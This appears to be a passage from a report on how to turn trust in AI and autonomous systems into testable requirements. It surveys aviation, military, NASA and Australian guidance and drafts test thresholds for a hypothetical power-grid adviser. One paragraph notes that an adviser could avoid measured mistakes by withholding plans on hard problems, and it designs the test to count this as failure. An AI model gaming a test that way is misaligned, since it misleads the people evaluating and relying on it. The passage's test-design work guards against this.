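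The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closer to a usable requirement. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning sorts applications by how they share work with people, from software that assists a pilot to software that teams with the pilot. It then sets objectives for safety, training data, explanations and human factors. Aviation already has numerical limits on how often dangerous failures may occur, so EASA can connect trustworthiness to those limits, which NIST and ISO/IEC cannot do for AI in general. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on turning this work into detailed specifications.

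### Checklists and questions for developers

An official definition of trustworthiness may not cover safety. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, September 2025) proposed a "trustworthiness metric" to the Pentagon's office for developmental testing. It took its definition of trustworthiness from a NIST glossary entry about information security, which covers how well a system protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, along with people's privacy. An AI system that advises power grid operators could meet this definition fully and still recommend plans that overload the lines.

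The metric measures how carefully people developed the system. The test lead and programme manager complete checklists covering, for example, whether end users helped write the requirements and whether the developers defined the limits of safe operation. Testers receive advice based on the answers. If the developers have defined limits for the hardware, the testers should test up to those limits. Otherwise, they should test the hardware until it fails.

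The metric could help a tester who is new to AI, but a team could satisfy every item and still build a system that gives poor advice. The slides set no minimum score, and Pomales and Charnetzki were still looking for partners to try the metric in pilot projects.

MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, uses open questions instead of boxes to tick. One is how users, experts and people affected by the AI could take part in its development. Beside each answer, the team must explain how and by when it will know that it has addressed the point. The team therefore sets its own standard, which could be demanding or trivial.

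In the accompanying report, MITRE (2024) justifies this approach by citing studies in which ethical principles had no effect on how people developed AI. One was a 2018 experiment in which reading a professional code of ethics did not noticeably change software developers' decisions. But developers could ignore a list of questions just as easily. Showing that the questions work better would require giving them to some teams and not others, then comparing the systems the two groups build.

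### Measuring soldiers' trust

In 2023 the Pentagon's research office and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE). The university's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems* says there were no established standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI.

Calibrated trust is a sensible aim, but a tester also needs to know how far trust can be from the right level and still be acceptable. The center's April 2025 guidebook recommends ways to develop and test lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning. It emphasises both the system's trustworthiness and the operator's trust, according to an outside summary, *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026). A companion report, *CaTE Data Curation for Trustworthy AI* (Clemens-Sewall, Cervantes and colleagues,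 2025), explains the steps of preparing data to developers and describes the strengths and weaknesses of each. It compiles practices from the academic literature and does not test them on a new system.

An Army laboratory set out to measure soldiers' trust in armed robots and drones. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports data from 114 soldiers at six events, from a table-top war game to live-fire exercises. The researchers thought existing questionnaires were too general for battle, so they wrote a new one with advice from experienced soldiers at West Point, the US military academy. In it, they asked soldiers whether they would prefer the AI or a "battle buddy" for jobs such as providing covering fire and avoiding friendly fire.

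The researchers then ran a factor analysis on answers from three of the events, which involved 67 soldiers. Three of the four factors they found made sense: whether the device worked and followed the plan, whether it was negligent or dangerous, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth consisted of positive questions about trust, but these had negative loadings. The researchers concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust", and suspected that some questions were confusing or covered two things at once.

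The live exercises had practical problems too. In one, the researchers assigned 18 soldiers to groups whose drones performed with different levels of success, a good way to test whether trust follows performance. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. An armed four-legged robot also malfunctioned, so only four of its six soldiers completed a round of practice. Mezzacappa and colleagues were still analysing their data when they published and had not proposed a level of trust that a weapon should reach.

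### The Pentagon's guidance for testers

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) does not use Pomales and Charnetzki's definition, although it appeared in the same month as their slides and came from the office they were supporting. It treats trust as personal and variable, and trustworthiness as a feature of the system that testers can measure more objectively. Above all, a trustworthy system has to perform effectively. It also has to be safe, secure, reliable, available, maintainable and understandable, to report problems it cannot handle, and to let people take control when these conditions fail. The guidebook's glossary defines neither "trust" nor "trustworthiness".

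The guidebook usefully explains why requirements go wrong. Suppose engineers want a robot arm to pick up a tool without hitting anything else. If they write that the arm must not touch objects and must grasp the tool, the two requirements contradict each other. If they list the objects to avoid, the arm may hit something that is not on the list. If they delete the requirement as untestable, the designer no longer knows what the arm should do.

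One recommended solution is *task-based certification*, in which testers can approve a machine for a few tasks and add more as evidence accumulates, much as a new pilot qualifies for simple flights before difficult ones. Testers break each task into smaller parts and choose measures such as accuracy, time and safety. A grid adviser might qualify first for failures of a single line and later for major storms. The method suits trust well because the company must specify what it is trusting the adviser to do. The Department of Defense acknowledges that the method is expensive and that judging complex decisions can be subjective.

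The guidebook also advises testers not to rely only on questionnaires when people and machines work together. If a person must approve each action, testers should check whether the screen helps that person make an informed decision. If the person only supervises, testers should check whether the system raises an alert when something is wrong and whether the person responds well.

Each programme has to choose its own pass marks. The Department of Defense has reason to be wary of fixed numbers in policy because of *Goodhart's law*: once a measure becomes a target, people find ways to meet it that make it a worse measure. The guidebook's methods come from testing experience, but it describes measures for teams of people and autonomous systems as immature. It covers military systems that act physically, so it doesn't cover a civilian system that only makes recommendations. The company could still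 borrow its methods.

### Readiness levels for trust

NASA began rating the maturity of space technologies in the 1970s, on a scale that now runs from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for success in real missions. Hobbs and colleagues adapted the idea to autonomous spacecraft. They proposed one nine-level scale for the technology and another for trust:

| Trust level | Who must find the system's performance acceptable and understandable |
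|---|---|
| 1–2 | Its designer |
| 3–4 | A tester, at level 4 in several conditions that include likely errors |
| 5–7 | An operator, first in simulation, then in a relevant environment, then in actual operation |
| 8 | An operator in several conditions, including some known to cause errors |
| 9 | The whole community of operators, in the same range of conditions |

The separate scales make a mismatch easy to see. If the technology is at level 3 and trust is at level 8, people are overconfident; the reverse suggests they are underconfident. The higher trust levels also require people to see the system in conditions where it is likely to fail.

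The trust scale has no questionnaire, test or number for deciding what counts as "acceptable". More acceptance also earns a higher level, even though good operators might accept a system for some jobs and reject it for others. Level 9 requires universal acceptance, so a single sceptic could keep a system from reaching it, and colleagues might press that person to agree.

The technology scale seems to contain a mistake. Level 6 requires flight software that meets all relevant standards, but level 7 requires only "early prototypes", in the same words as level 3. An engineer applying the scale would probably notice this. Hobbs and colleagues illustrated the levels only with a hypothetical spacecraft docking and asked readers to report any attempts to use them.

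Their advice to gain trust gradually has more practical support. Operators can let a system make decisions without acting on them, then check those decisions. NASA took a gradual approach with AEGIS, software that chooses targets for a Mars rover's instruments. Engineers first sent it to the Opportunity rover in 2009, when the rover had been on Mars for nearly six years. Its main mission was over, so they could accept more risk. They let AEGIS carry out more steps as their confidence grew. AEGIS later went into routine use on the Curiosity rover and became part of the main mission of the next rover, Perseverance. Similarly, a grid company could run its adviser in the background for a year and compare its plans with what operators did.

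### What the Australian workshop recommended

In the brief on the Australian workshop, Assaad suggests that governments could regulate trust according to risk, as they already do with safety. In a separate 2024 paper, Assaad proposed a risk-based framework for assuring the people in human-machine teams. For the grid company, a risk-based approach might mean light checks on an adviser that schedules next month's maintenance and strict checks on an adviser for emergencies. The brief does not define the risk levels or the evidence each would need.

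The brief also considers how to encourage makers to assure trustworthiness when no law requires it. Its example is ANCAP, an independent organisation that rates the safety of new cars in Australia and New Zealand. The ratings are voluntary, but carmakers compete for good ones. A similar scheme for trustworthy AI would first need something like a crash test, so that buyers could compare products on the same scale.

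The workshop led to four recommendations:

1. Agree on a vocabulary for trust in each context.
2. Draw up a taxonomy of what autonomous and AI-enabled systems can and cannot do in each context.
3. Educate the public about these capabilities and limitations, so that people's trust is better calibrated.
4. Have people from different disciplines, and those with a stake in the result, design solutions together.

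Others have done some of this work. The Pentagon's guidebook gives military testers a vocabulary, but the slides from September 2025 show that even one office has not settled on a single definition. The SAE levels provide part of a taxonomy for cars. The Army laboratory involved soldiers in designing its questionnaire, and MITRE's questions encourage developers to involve users. These efforts are American or international, and several predate the workshop, so they are not evidence that anyone acted on its recommendations. Public education has received the least attention, since all the guidance described here is for specialists.

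### Requirements for the grid adviser

The grid company can now replace "operators must trust it" with claims that a tester could disprove. The thresholds in this table are illustrative. A real company would set them based on the possible consequences of each kind of failure.

| What the company wants | Illustrative requirement | Test result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans | In at least 95% of the emergencies it covers, the adviser gives a plan that brings every line within its limits | No more than 38 failures in 1,000 simulated emergencies |
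| No disastrous plans | Fewer than one plan in 1,000 cuts off a hospital | No such plan in 3,000 simulated emergencies |
| Operators follow good advice | They accept at least 90% of good plans within three minutes | At least 871 of 950 good plans accepted |
| Operators resist bad advice | They reject at least 80% of bad plans within three minutes | At least 45 of 50 bad plans rejected |
| Safe behaviour outside intended conditions | If vital data are missing or contradictory, the adviser withholds its plan and explains why at least 99% of the time | No plan given in 300 such cases, and a correct reason each time |
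| Operators can manage alone | When the adviser withholds a plan, they complete the manual procedure in time in at least 95% of cases | No more than one failure in 100 drills |

The thresholds for passing the tests are stricter than the requirements because an inadequate system could do well by luck. An adviser that failed in exactly 5 percent of emergencies would have less than a 5 percent chance of failing 38 or fewer times in 1,000 trials. The other thresholds give at least roughly the same protection, if the trials are independent and resemble real emergencies.

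The requirements must also be compatible. In some storms, every possible plan would overload a line. If the contract required a plan in every emergency but prohibited overloads, no adviser could meet both requirements in those storms. The instructions for the robot arm had the same flaw. The company should therefore test for good plans only in emergencies that have a safe solution. It should count a withheld plan in these tests as a failure, because otherwise a supplier could avoid mistakes by having the adviser withhold plans whenever a problem was difficult. A separate test should use emergencies with no safe solution and require the adviser to report that none exists.

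To test the operators, the company could have 20 of them each respond to 50 plans in a simulator. About 5 percent of the plans should be bad, because operators who see a bad plan every few minutes will probably check more carefully than they would at work. At three minutes per plan, each operator would need two and a half hours, preferably split over several sessions with the usual interruptions.

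Each operator would see only two or three bad plans, too few to show which operators need more training. Decisions by the same person are also not fully independent, so the company should be less confident in the result than if 1,000 different operators had each judged one plan.

The requirements to follow good advice and to resist bad advice have to be applied together. Operators who accepted 95 percent of plans at random, to match the adviser's reliability, would accept about 902 good plans, enough to meet the first requirement, but would reject only two or three bad ones.

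Operators may fail to meet the requirement to resist bad advice because a bad plan looks exactly like a good one on the screen. In that case, the company needs a better display or an automatic check of each plan. The company should also test operators without an adviser in similar emergencies, because an adviser can satisfy every row of the table and still be no better than the operators alone. It should repeat the relevant tests after any update that could change the plans or how operators see them.

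### Whether the word "trust" adds anything

None of these requirements contains the word "trust", and adding a minimum trust score could do harm. Suppose the contract also required an average of at least 5 out of 7 on a trust questionnaire. If operators followed good plans and rejected bad ones but averaged only 4.5, the company would have to turn down an adviser that they used well. The supplier might then make the screen friendlier, which could raise the score but also lead operators to accept more bad plans. Even an average of 6 would be no reason to approve the adviser if operators accepted most bad plans. This supports Tate's view that "trust" is too general a word to guide developers.

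Measuring trust is more useful when operators fail a test. If they reject too many good plans, the company could ask how many of the next 100 plans they expect to be right. Operators who answer 60, when the true figure is 95, probably need to see more of the adviser's record. For those who answer 95 and still reject good plans, the company should look for another cause, such as a confusing display or too little time.

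Trust may also matter after approval. In the simulator, operators have to respond to every plan, but at work they may be able to ignore the adviser or switch it off. If their stated trust fell sharply after a blackout, the company would have a reason to check whether they were still using the adviser. The company could not conclude much from the score alone, because stated trust is a poor guide to which people will use a system.

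The company can also use the word "trust" to find requirements it has missed. The table covers the adviser and its operators but leaves out the people who lose electricity when there is not enough for everyone. If the company asked residents what they would need to know before trusting the adviser, some might say they need to know that it won't always cut off the same district. The company could then set a limit on how often any district loses power and test the adviser's plans against that limit.
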